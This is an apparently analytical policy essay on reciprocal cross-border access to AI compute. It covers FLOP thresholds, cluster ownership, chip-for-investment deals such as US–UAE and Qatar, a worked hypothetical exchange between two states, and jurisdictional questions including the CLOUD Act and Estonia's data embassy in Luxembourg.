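# Reciprocal Cross-Border Access to AI Compute and Its Effect on International Oversight

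## Compute, its owners, and what oversight means

Compute is the processing capacity that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of it comes from accelerators, chips built for AI calculation, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. The best known are the graphics processors (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. Users can run work on accelerators over a network, so they need not be in the same country as the machines. A guest is a state, company or laboratory that runs its work on machines in another country, the host state. A provider is the company that operates the machines and sells or grants access to them.

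Reciprocal compute access is an arrangement in which two sides exchange compute, or one provides it in return for something else of value, such as investment, energy or territory. Such deals put AI work that concerns one government inside another's borders. This matters for oversight, which means monitoring compute, controlling its export, and verifying international agreements about it.

### Training and inference

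In a training run, accelerators pass a very large body of text or images through a model, measure how far its predictions miss, and adjust its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour. They repeat this for weeks or months. The chips have to share their adjustments all the time, so developers usually pack them close together and join them with fast links. The usual measure of a run's size is its total FLOP, one FLOP being one arithmetic operation, and lawmakers have borrowed it. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, describe the two best-known thresholds. The European Union's AI Act puts stricter duties on models above 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report plans for runs above 10^26. (President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.)

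Inference is the ordinary use of a finished model, in which accelerators run the weights to answer a request piece by piece. Each request occupies a few machines briefly, and the cost comes from the number of requests. Raw arithmetic capacity is a poorer guide to inference speed, which also depends on memory and the links between chips. According to *AI chips*, a collection of data and reports from the research group Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

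The same accelerators can often be used for both training and inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and a combined category of research and training. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments, and less to the final training runs that legal thresholds are meant to cover. A host state that counts a guest's chips can therefore work out how much computing the guest could do, but it can't tell from the count whether the guest is building a new model or answering customers' questions.

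### Who has a hand on one cluster

Remote access means using a machine over a network from another place, without the machine crossing a border. The guest uploads code and data, the provider allots machines, and the results come back over the same connection, so nothing passes through customs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of the largest systems, warns that a system's location does not settle who uses it, since many are open to customers through the cloud.

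Ownership is hardly a better guide. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, a very large American data centre, and Anthropic, a competitor of SpaceXAI, as the user. Epoch AI calculated from chip purchases that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

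One cluster can therefore answer to seven parties, though a single company often fills several of the roles.

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Its direct buyers, requests for repairs and software; seldom the work itself | Further deliveries, support and updates |
| Chip owner | Where its chips are and what rent they earn | The lease, on the terms of the contract |
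| Provider | The customer's account, number of machines, hours, power draw and network traffic | One customer's access, at once |
| Host state | The building, its power supply and imported hardware; the provider's records, if local law can compel them | Electricity, permits and network links; it can also seize the machines |
| Provider's home state | Whatever it obliges the provider to report, including from abroad | The provider's dealings with particular customers or countries |
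| Guest | Its own code, data and results | Its own jobs and its payments |
| Model developer, where this is not the guest | Requests to a model it serves itself; little once it has handed over the weights | Access to a model it serves; it cannot recall weights |

Contracts and encryption affect how much a provider can see. If a guest rents whole machines and encrypts its data, the provider may see little more than power draw and traffic volumes.

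The guest, the host state and the provider differ in what they know about the computing and what they can stop. The guest knows exactly what is running, but it is the party that everyone else wants to watch. The host state can shut down the whole data center, but it knows little about the work inside beyond how much electricity it uses. Only the provider both knows who its customers are and can stop one of them without stopping the rest, which helps explain why so many proposals for compute oversight begin with cloud companies.

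A chip designer has large commercial leverage. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia chips make up over 60 percent of the world's AI compute. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company imposed a 51 percent non-Chinese quota on cloud partners abroad in November 2026. Nvidia can exert this influence without inspecting anyone's work, presumably by threatening to withhold future shipments. Nvidia itself depends on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip.

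Governments can influence a cluster through any of these companies. A provider's home state can give the provider orders about machines anywhere, and the chip designer's home state can set conditions on the hardware that apply wherever it goes. The developer's home state can intervene too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how a US directive of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide.

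### Where the compute is

Most AI compute is in the United States. Epoch AI put the American share of GPU cluster performance at about three-quarters in May 2025 and China's at 15 percent. As of October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the United States 72 percent and China about 10 percent, including the chips China makes itself. This newer estimate draws on customs records and covers chips since 2022. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power behind the most capable AI systems, known as frontier systems.

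Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American compute advantage over China at nine to one, while Epoch AI's newer shares imply about seven to one. Some of the difference may come from what each author counts. For example, a data centre in Norway controlled by an American company could be counted under either country, and reciprocal access produces more compute of this kind.

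Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses a chip's peak speed as a multiple of one Nvidia H100's. Such totals quickly go out of date because the capacity that chipmakers add doubles every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that five leading American developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, which is a little over a third of the world total if the two counts refer to roughly the same date. Epoch AI also found that a great deal of AI compute lies outside the top laboratories, so a government that monitored only those laboratories would miss much of it.

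Countries other than the two leaders host little AI compute. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) found in *The Compute Coalition* that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known site in operation. Their financial model suggests that companies look abroad to avoid delays. A year's delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, so a company should be willing to pay at least double American power prices to start a year sooner. A country that can connect a site quickly can therefore attract companies even if its electricity is expensive.

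China's compute is harder to measure, and Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how outsiders estimate it. For *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) bought satellite images and counted the cooling units on and around the buildings. They inferred 286 megawatts of capacity for computing equipment from the heat those units could remove. Using records of Huawei's chip sales to estimate the likely mix of chips in the buildings already operating, they arrived at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 percent of the total at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Cottier and Bye could not determine who uses the machines, beyond saying that the campus probably serves many customers.

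### Monitoring, export control and verification

Monitoring is ongoing observation of who uses compute, how much, and for what. Satellite images help show how much is used. To identify users, governments have turned to know-your-customer rules, which require providers to establish who their customers are, as banks do. Biden's order called for cloud companies to make such checks so that officials could learn whether foreigners were training models in American data centres. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without checks of this kind, the US government cannot know how China uses compute or how Chinese users get round existing rules.

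Under export controls, a state forbids transfers of goods and technology to foreigners or requires a licence for them. A rule written only for physical shipments does not cover remote access. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency responsible for US export controls, issued an interim rule to close this gap (BIS, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips have needed a licence since 19 November if they go into data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

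Verification means checking whether a party to an agreement keeps its commitments, with evidence the other parties can trust. The need for trust makes this harder than monitoring. A provider's log may satisfy its own government, but a rival government has little reason to believe it. Bernabei and colleagues discuss a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants. It would track the world's chips and check that developers' compute use matches their stated purposes. Software built into the chips might help by recording samples of a model's weights, or whether a run had passed a threshold. They also raise difficult questions about who the verifiers would be, why anyone should trust them, and how to secure the information they collect.

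### The question that foreign hosting raises

When a laboratory trains a model at home, one government has authority over the laboratory and the data center, and usually over the compute provider. Other countries learn only what that government chooses to tell them. When the training moves abroad, the host state can also observe some of it. The host issues the data center's permits, can measure its power supply, and may be able to demand the provider's records or send inspectors. A well-drafted reciprocal access agreement could turn these possibilities into rights. Those rights would be very useful for an international agreement on AI, because each party would have some of the evidence about the other on its own territory.

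Using compute in another country can also leave neither state overseeing the work. The host state may treat the work as a foreign matter, while the user's government treats the machines as outside its territory. A digital embassy is a data centre, or part of one, that the host agrees to treat as subject to the guest state's law. It makes the problem worse if the host gives up inspection and the guest state never takes it up.

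Chinese companies' rental of Nvidia chips abroad is the best illustration so far. Such rental could be legal. In August 2026 a US agency was still mapping how it worked, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*. The amounts are largely guesswork. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be accessing between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents this way, with the low end more likely. It also cites an estimate by ChinaTalk's analysts of about 1 million, enough to raise China's access to compute by at least 80 percent. Between them, the chips' designer, owners, providers and hosts had records of all these machines, but no government had combined those records.

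Forms of oversight can also conflict. A state that lets a rival rent its machines gives up some export control, but it may be able to monitor how the rival uses them and can cut off access. If the state refuses, the rival has more reason to build or smuggle its own machines, which the state can neither monitor nor shut off. The better choice depends on how much of the rival's use the state can monitor.

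### The sample agreement

In a hypothetical case, State A has 500,000 accelerators on its soil and State B has 40,000. Each lets the other use 20,000 for five years. Every accelerator has a peak of 10^15 operations per second, but users achieve only 40 percent of that because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The peak is close to an H100's in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so the two states can be compared with real cases. State B has about half as much compute as Horinger. State A has rather less than SpaceXAI alone was using in December 2025, so it is a substantial host but far smaller than the United States.

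After the exchange A works with 480,000 accelerators at home and 20,000 in B. B works with 20,000 at home and 20,000 in A. The share of its compute that each uses abroad is:

- A: 20,000 / 500,000 = 4 percent
- B: 20,000 / 40,000 = 50 percent

Neither side ends up with more accelerators, so any gain must come from where the machines are, whose law covers them, or what each side can learn about the other. Their exposure is very unequal, because B loses half its compute if A alone ends the arrangement, while A loses one accelerator in 25 if B alone ends it. B also has more to monitor relative to its size, since half the accelerators on its soil serve a foreign user.

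Together, the 20,000 chips perform 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP a day. A guest that used all of them for a single training run would pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks and reach 10^26 FLOP in 145 days. Over the five years, either side could complete twelve 10^26 FLOP runs on the other's territory.

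## Choosing what the two sides exchange

In the sample agreement, each state gives the other the use of 20,000 accelerators. Few real agreements are so symmetrical. A state that wants foreign compute is usually short of chips, so it offers money, land, electricity, or a promise about how it will use AI. What the states exchange affects oversight as well as price, because it determines who owns the machines, who runs them, and what each government can withhold if the other breaks the agreement.

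### Machine time for machine time

Europe and Japan already swap time on supercomputers. The terms appear in *EU-Japan Partnership*, a call for proposals in CORDIS, the European Union's research database. The call names Japan's Fugaku and Europe's LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5. The EU expected each side to set aside time for the other's researchers, under each machine's existing access policy. Japanese participants bring their own funding.

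The resulting project, HANAMI, is small. Science|Business' *EU and Japan agree to share supercomputers in groundbreaking deal* (2023) put its budget at up to €5 million over three years, for 14 European and 10 Japanese research organisations working on climate, medicine and materials. The organisations move existing programs to an unfamiliar kind of machine and test how well they run. The European systems have accelerators and Fugaku doesn't, so each side gets to use a kind of machine it lacks at home. This is a good reason to trade machine time, but it doesn't apply when the machines are identical, as in the sample agreement.

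EuroHPC JU, the joint undertaking that buys supercomputers for the EU and its partner countries, controls 35 percent of the time on its smaller systems and up to 50 percent on larger ones. According to its *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, universities, public bodies and companies qualify if they are established in the EU or in a country associated with certain EU programmes, including the research programme Horizon Europe. They apply to a call for a particular kind of use, and reviewers assess their proposals. Successful applicants pay nothing, but in return they acknowledge the machine in their publications, help publicise the results, and submit a report when their allocation ends.

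Japanese teams may soon be able to use this ordinary route. The EU and Japan concluded negotiations on Japan's association with Horizon Europe in late 2025, according to the European Commission's *Europe and Japan push supercomputing boundaries*. HANAMI, a three-year project that started in 2024, is nearly over.

EuroHPC's users explain their work before they start and report on it afterwards, which is more than most commercial cloud customers would accept. This suits scientists because they intend to publish anyway. A company training a commercial model would object to outside reviewers reading its plans, but a host could still ask it for a short statement of purpose at the start and a report at the end.

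### Chips for investment

The best-known exchange of chips for investment is the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, which the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced in May 2025. Many of the figures quoted about it come from anonymous sources, so anyone using it as a precedent should separate the official terms from the reported ones.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity, starting with 1 GW. G42, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI company, builds the campus, and American companies help operate it. The compute is reserved for large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers. In return, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE commits to "invest in, build,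 or finance" American data centres at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. This commitment is part of a ten-year, $1.4 trillion investment plan.

The chip numbers come from the press. In *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips*, Freifeld cited two unnamed sources who said a preliminary agreement allowed the UAE 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025. G42 would get 20 percent of them (100,000 a year), and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would get the rest. The arrangement would last at least through 2027 and possibly until 2030. The Commerce Department's announcement gave no quantity, and MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* noted that the White House and State Department had not said which chips the campus would use. In October 2025, *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) still described the total as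 uncertain.

It is harder to establish what has arrived. TechInformed, relaying reports by Reuters and Bloomberg, wrote that the Commerce Department licensed several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips after the UAE committed to a "reciprocal investment amount" in the United States. In November 2025 the department authorised up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's newest generation, each for G42 and its Saudi counterpart Humain, according to Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*. Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement* reported that at a joint meeting in March 2026, American officials called their chip commitments "ironclad" and the Emiratis reaffirmed the $1.4 trillion. The ambassador confirmed the first delivery in May, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

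In July the United States dropped the licence requirement for the UAE government and for approved companies, including G42 (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). By August the Abu Dhabi company Aleria had deployed 16,000 Nvidia chips as part of an expansion that included an American data centre (CairoScene, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI*). Under the reported schedule, G42 alone would have received 200,000 chips by the end of 2026. The November authorisation covered 35,000, and outsiders can no longer use licences to track later shipments to G42.

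The campus is still at an early stage. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that two buildings were complete for the first 200 megawatts (MW). That matches the plan for 2026 in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025), although the embassy later promised 500 MW for the same year. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy report that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia chips on a little over 200 MW in December 2025. At that ratio, the two buildings have room for about 100,000 chips and the full campus for about 2.5 million. Adding 500,000 chips a year would fill the campus in five years, so the reported chip numbers at least fit the official plan.

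In the matching commitment, "large" could refer to megawatts, floor space or money, and the White House gave no deadline. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a 1 GW AI data centre at almost $40 billion, so matching the whole campus would cost up to $200 billion, about a seventh of the $1.4 trillion. Financing an American data centre also doesn't give the UAE the right to use its machines. Investment is reciprocal, but the access is mostly for American companies using machines in Abu Dhabi.

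Qatar's agreement is easier to assess because the American government published how the chips are split between local and American companies. Under the terms in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), Qatar may receive up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. QAI's share is therefore a third, compared with a reported fifth for G42. The announcement mentions a $1.2 trillion economic partnership, but no duty to match particular data centres.

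A state that trades chips for investment has more leverage before delivery than after, because it can refuse further shipments but can't easily recover chips it has already sent. The investor worries that the chips won't arrive. When Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November 2026 (he has since returned), Hancock wrote that Gulf governments' more immediate concern was whether the upheaval would make Washington reluctant to approve more chips. Both sides could reduce their risk by dividing the deal into stages, with each part of the investment due only when the matching chips are running.

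### Territory and energy for a share of capacity

A host with spare electricity may prefer to receive compute instead of money. It provides a site and power, a foreign company brings the machines, and the host gets some of the capacity. Training suits this arrangement because the machines need not be near users, a point GZERO Media (2026) makes in explaining why Trinidad and Tobago appeals to developers. Inference usually has to be closer to users because even small delays matter.

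Cheap electricity is worth less in such a bargain than a host might expect. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper (Lokshin, 2026), models trade in compute among 85 countries. Each country produces compute from hardware, electricity and buildings, and foreign buyers face added costs for network delay and for distrust of the country where the machines stand. Hardware accounts for roughly 90 percent of the cost of a unit of compute, and its price is much the same everywhere, so production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent between countries. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest producer in the model, but it has just 5 MW installed and almost no foreign investment in data centres. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most investment among developing countries, although their costs are mid-range.

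Lokshin concludes that the binding constraint is institutional credibility: enforceable data rules, stable regulation, dependable power contracts, access to finance, and good political relations with buyers. Finance costs alone can cancel out the advantage of cheap power. A local operator whose cost of capital is ten percentage points higher than that of a large cloud company in a rich country pays an extra $0.29 per accelerator-hour, about four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers. For 20,000 accelerators over five years, or 876 million hours, the more expensive finance would add about $254 million, while the difference in electricity costs would be about $64 million. The effect of distrust is less certain because it is much harder to measure than electricity costs.

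Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, modelled a data centre over twelve years in each of ten countries. They put speed first because, in the model, a one-year delay costs an American site more than a doubling of electricity prices. They estimate that a project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the UAE and 24 in the United States, before allowing for delays from the war in Iran. With one more year of delay, the United States would fall to fifth place, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. They caution that the trends are more reliable than any single figure.

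Lokshin's model is about whether a country can sell compute to buyers who may distrust it, while the Carnegie model is about where a company that can finance itself should build. Speed matters most to a company that already trusts the host, but a host without credibility may never reach the permitting stage. Cheap power is not the deciding factor in either model.

This also suggests how much capacity a host can reasonably ask for. If hardware is 90 percent of the cost, a host that provides the land, buildings and electricity for free covers about a tenth, which would pay for the use of 2,000 accelerators out of 20,000. Opening a year sooner adds about 5.5 percent to the value of the American site in the Carnegie analysis, so a fast host could ask for somewhat more. The Gulf companies' shares are larger, but they are permissions to buy chips, not free capacity.

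The host also bears environmental burdens that the guest may not notice. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) estimates that a cluster of 1,024 GPUs in the UAE uses 34.3 million litres of water a year. At that rate, 20,000 accelerators would use about 670 million litres a year in one of the most water-stressed countries. In India the main burden is carbon. A cluster of the same size there causes 13,795 tons of carbon dioxide emissions a year, about seven times as much as in Kenya.

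A host that receives machine time instead of money needs staff who understand the cluster and users who run work on it. It will know more about the site than a host that only collects rent, which could help with monitoring. For the same reason, a guest with valuable models will probably want the host's share on separate hardware or ask for a digital embassy.

### Pooled facilities

Several states can also pay for a facility together and divide its time, as they do through EuroHPC. It paid half the €273 million for Jupiter, a supercomputer in Germany. An official quoted by Science|Business called the full price very significant even for a country of Germany's size. Building a 1 GW AI site would cost more than a hundred times as much as Jupiter, so a pool built for science is a poor guide to the cost of a frontier AI project.

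The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* nevertheless argues that "AI bridge powers", countries outside the United States and China, could together produce frontier models within a few years. It points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in such countries, but concedes that keeping up would probably take much more investment. Leicht's *The Moonshot* adds that these countries' capital markets are too shallow, so governments would have to pay, and none could do so alone. It also argues that these countries should expect American pressure, which might extend to trade and security cooperation.

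Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy propose a coalition of democracies that would include the United States. Members would combine their sites, power, capital and supply chains without necessarily sharing one facility. They would approve each other's data-centre investments quickly, do joint research on AI safety, and adopt common standards for transparency and incident reporting. American membership would remove much of the pressure that Leicht expects and make chips easier to get. It would also leave the other members dependent on the United States, from which many of them want more independence.

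Countries with almost no compute need a different kind of pool. Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* summarises a UN forum session whose moderator proposed a "GAVI for AI", named after the alliance that has widened access to vaccines since 2000. Donors would pay and recipients would offer little compute in return, so the scheme would be closer to aid than to exchange unless recipients took on obligations.

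Pooling could help oversight because several governments would share one operator and one set of records, and a member that suspected misuse could check without asking a foreign provider. But a pool of allies gives rivals no evidence. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out an American-led partnership that starts with a pilot project, increases investment based on the results, absorbs the remaining projects, and only then seeks agreements with adversaries. If the members designed their records only for allies, they might have to rebuild the system before a rival would trust it.

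### Access in return for safety obligations

A state can get compute in exchange for a promise about how it will behave. The usual model is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for a promised share in peaceful nuclear technology (Article IV). *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, argues that an agreement on extreme AI risks needs the same structure. By its count, 118 countries belong to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance. Most of them care more about getting the technology than restraining it, and they won't accept rules that seem designed to keep them behind.

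Stauffacher would limit the binding rules to loss of control over the most advanced systems and to biological, cyber or military misuse. The rules would cover only models trained with roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP that are also well beyond earlier models in ability. In exchange, countries would get help with adapting open models, regional compute centres, and "access windows" into machines that already exist in partner countries. Access windows are the closest of these to reciprocal compute access. They also avoid a problem with donated hardware, which Stauffacher notes is useless without power, connections and engineers.

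The NPT is also a warning, because many countries in the Global South think the promise in its Article IV was not fully kept. Stauffacher concludes that access to AI has to be "real, funded, and early". An agreement could meet this test by specifying the accelerator-hours, the start dates and who pays, and by starting the recipient's duties only when the machines are available.

A country with a few hundred accelerators gives up little by promising not to train a frontier model, so that promise alone is worth little to the provider. The provider gains more if the country also agrees not to host anyone else's unreported training run and to admit inspectors to any large data centre built on its soil. Those duties would matter most if strict rules elsewhere drove developers to look for new hosts.

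The provider can also limit what the guest can do by limiting the size of the grant. Each accelerator in the sample agreement performs about 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP in five years, so a grant of fewer than 1,585 accelerators can't reach 10^26 FLOP in that time unless the guest combines them with machines elsewhere. Such a grant would still be more than enough to adapt open models to local languages or medicine.

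This limit weakens with time. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. If that continued for five years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 180. The same 1,585 accelerators could then match the performance of a present-day 10^26 FLOP run in about ten days. Stauffacher proposes regular reviews of the threshold, and the size of each grant would need regular review too.

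### Measuring whether the exchange is equal

An exchange of equal numbers of chips can be very unequal in computing power. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) put G42's possible purchases at the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s. If G42 received 100,000 chips a year for three years, each would have to match between three and five H100s to reach that total. A state that swapped such chips one-for-one for H100s would give away most of their value.

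A better measure is the number of operations each guest can actually perform. In the sample agreement, each side's 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second comes to 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP over five years. The table shows how this total changes while the number in the contract stays at 20,000 accelerators.

| Change on one side | What that side's guest receives in five years |
|---|---|
| None | 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP |
| The host's own jobs go first, and the guest gets 75 percent of the hours | 0.95 × 10^27 FLOP |
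| The machines start a year late, with no extension | 1.01 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Halfway through, the host installs chips four times as fast | 3.15 × 10^27 FLOP |
| The chips stand in five separate sites of 4,000 | The same total, but a 10^26 FLOP run at one site takes about two years instead of 145 days |

Replacing chips has the largest effect. If State A upgrades the machines that B uses and B cannot afford to do the same, A gives 2.5 times as much as it receives. But A could instead put the new chips in its own buildings, leave B with the old ones, and still comply with the contract. The parties should therefore agree on who decides on replacements, who pays for them, and whether the guest is entitled to a number of chips or a level of performance.

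Energy matters less, though it often gets more attention. At about two kilowatts per accelerator, close to the ratio at Abilene, 20,000 accelerators need 40 MW. A difference of $10 per megawatt-hour between the two countries would be worth about $17.5 million over five years, which the parties can settle with a cash payment. Lost priority in the queue is harder to compensate with money, because a guest that loses its machines during a training run may miss a product launch or a research deadline.

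A workable contract would state the type of chip, the minimum hours, how many chips must be in one place, and how quickly the host must replace failed ones. The parties could compare deliveries every three months and make up any shortfall in machine time, so neither could postpone most of its contribution to the final year.

To keep such an account, both sides need a record of machine hours and interruptions that each accepts as accurate. It would also show how much compute each guest used, which is part of what monitoring requires, but not what the guest computed. When a state pays with investment, the parties can settle the bill without a record of use, and a government that wants one has to negotiate for it separately.

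## Settling whose law applies

A record of machine hours helps oversight only if the governments that need it have a legal right to see it. When a guest runs its work abroad, at least three states can claim authority over the same machine, and their orders may conflict. The parties can agree in advance whose law governs what. Some go further and make the data centre a digital embassy, which protects the guest from the host but may also keep inspectors out.

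### Three claims on one machine

The host state's claim comes from its territory. Its planning, data-protection and criminal laws apply to the building and everyone in it, its police can enter with a warrant, and its courts can seize machines to settle a debt. The provider's home state has authority over the company, wherever its machines are. The guest's state has authority over the laboratory that sends the work, and may forbid it to disclose data or models to foreigners. US export law also applies to American chips abroad.

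International lawyers distinguish between making rules and enforcing them. A state may make rules about what its companies do overseas, but its officers may not search a building in another country unless that country consents. Without that consent, only the host country can send police to the machine, and the provider's home state has to work through the company, which it can fine until an employee retrieves the data remotely.

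The best-known law of this kind is the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which grew out of a dispute over emails Microsoft stored in Dublin. An appeals court held in 2016 that an American warrant did not apply to them, and Congress changed the law while the case was before the Supreme Court. A provider under American jurisdiction must now hand over data in its possession or control even if the data are abroad. Prosecutors still need a warrant for the contents of a customer's files. The statute that the Act amended covers companies that sell storage or processing to the public, which includes the ordinary rental of accelerators. A facility that serves a single foreign government might fall outside it.

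Suppose an American cloud company operates the 20,000 accelerators in State A that State B uses under the sample agreement. A laboratory from State B is training a model on them. An American prosecutor suspects the laboratory started from stolen weights and obtains a warrant for the saved copies of the model and the training logs. State A forbids companies to give data held in its territory to a foreign authority except through State A's courts. State B has classified the model as a state secret. State A's AI regulator also demands the logs, to check whether the run has passed 10^26 FLOP.

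Each of these orders is lawful in the state that issued it, but the provider can't obey them all. If it complies with the warrant, it breaks the law in A and probably its contract with B. If it refuses, an American court can hold it in contempt.

The CLOUD Act gives the provider 14 days to ask the court to cancel or narrow the order, on the ground that the customer is not American and that disclosure would risk breaking a foreign law. The provider can do this only if the foreign law is that of a government that has an agreement with the United States under the Act, as the United Kingdom and Australia do. Otherwise the provider must rely on an older doctrine, under which the judge weighs the two countries' interests and may still enforce the order.

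A treaty between A and B can settle the dispute over the regulator's demand, but it can't remove the American claim, because the United States is not a party to it. The treaty can also require the provider to warn both governments of any foreign order unless a court forbids the warning. The guest can protect itself further by keeping the encryption keys, since the CLOUD Act doesn't oblige a provider to decrypt what it can't read. This protects stored files better than a running job, because chips normally work on unencrypted data. Confidential computing, in which the hardware shields a job from the machine's operator, narrows this gap. The surest protection against the Act is a provider with no American presence, though the guest would still need to check which other governments can give that provider orders.

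### Why the Vienna Convention may not cover a data centre

Embassies already have the kind of protection a guest wants. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the host's officials may not enter an embassy without the head of mission's consent, and the embassy's archives are inviolable wherever they are, so a server in an embassy's basement would be reasonably safe.

A separate data centre is less likely to qualify for protection under the Convention, which covers buildings that a state uses for diplomatic functions such as representing itself and negotiating with the host. Backing up a population register hardly fits that description, and training a commercial model fits it even less. The sending state also needs the host's express consent to open mission offices outside the city where it has its embassy. A government might argue that its stored records are diplomatic archives,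 but it would struggle to argue that a private laboratory's model weights are too.

Estonia faced this uncertainty when it wanted to keep copies of its essential records abroad. In Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, Professor Walden doubted whether the Convention's rules could be enforced for a rack of servers, since much would depend on the host's attitude. The Estonian lawyer Laura Kask said her country did not want to be the first to test the point in court, so Estonia negotiated a separate treaty instead.

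### Estonia's data centre in Luxembourg

Estonia and Luxembourg signed their agreement in June 2017. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026), a data centre in Betzdorf holds four Estonian records: the land, population and business registers and the state gazette. The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation* (2017), the bill that put the treaty before Luxembourg's parliament, contains the full text and a memorandum from Luxembourg's government.

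The treaty protects the rooms, the equipment and the data separately. Luxembourg may not search or requisition the rooms, and no official may enter without approval from Estonia's representative. Luxembourg may presume approval in a fire or another emergency that endangers safety. (The Vienna Convention has no such presumption for embassies, though its 1963 counterpart for consulates does.) The equipment is immune from every form of legal process. The data count as Estonian state archives, so they would stay protected even outside the building. Estonia may encrypt its communications, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict them.

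The treaty does not transfer territory or declare that Estonian law applies in the rooms, although Estonia's chief information officer, Siim Sikkut, told Euronews (2019) that the site was "our territory, our jurisdiction". International and EU law govern the agreement, supplemented where applicable by Luxembourg law. According to Luxembourg's memorandum, the centre is not legally an embassy and its staff receive no personal immunity. An Estonian technician who committed a crime there could face a Luxembourg court, although the police would need Estonia's permission to examine the scene.

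Either state can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then hand the equipment and archives only to Estonia's authorised representative. If nobody can identify one, as might happen if another country occupied Estonia, Luxembourg must guard the archives as carefully as its own until a legal representative appears. This may be the most valuable promise in the treaty for a government that fears invasion.

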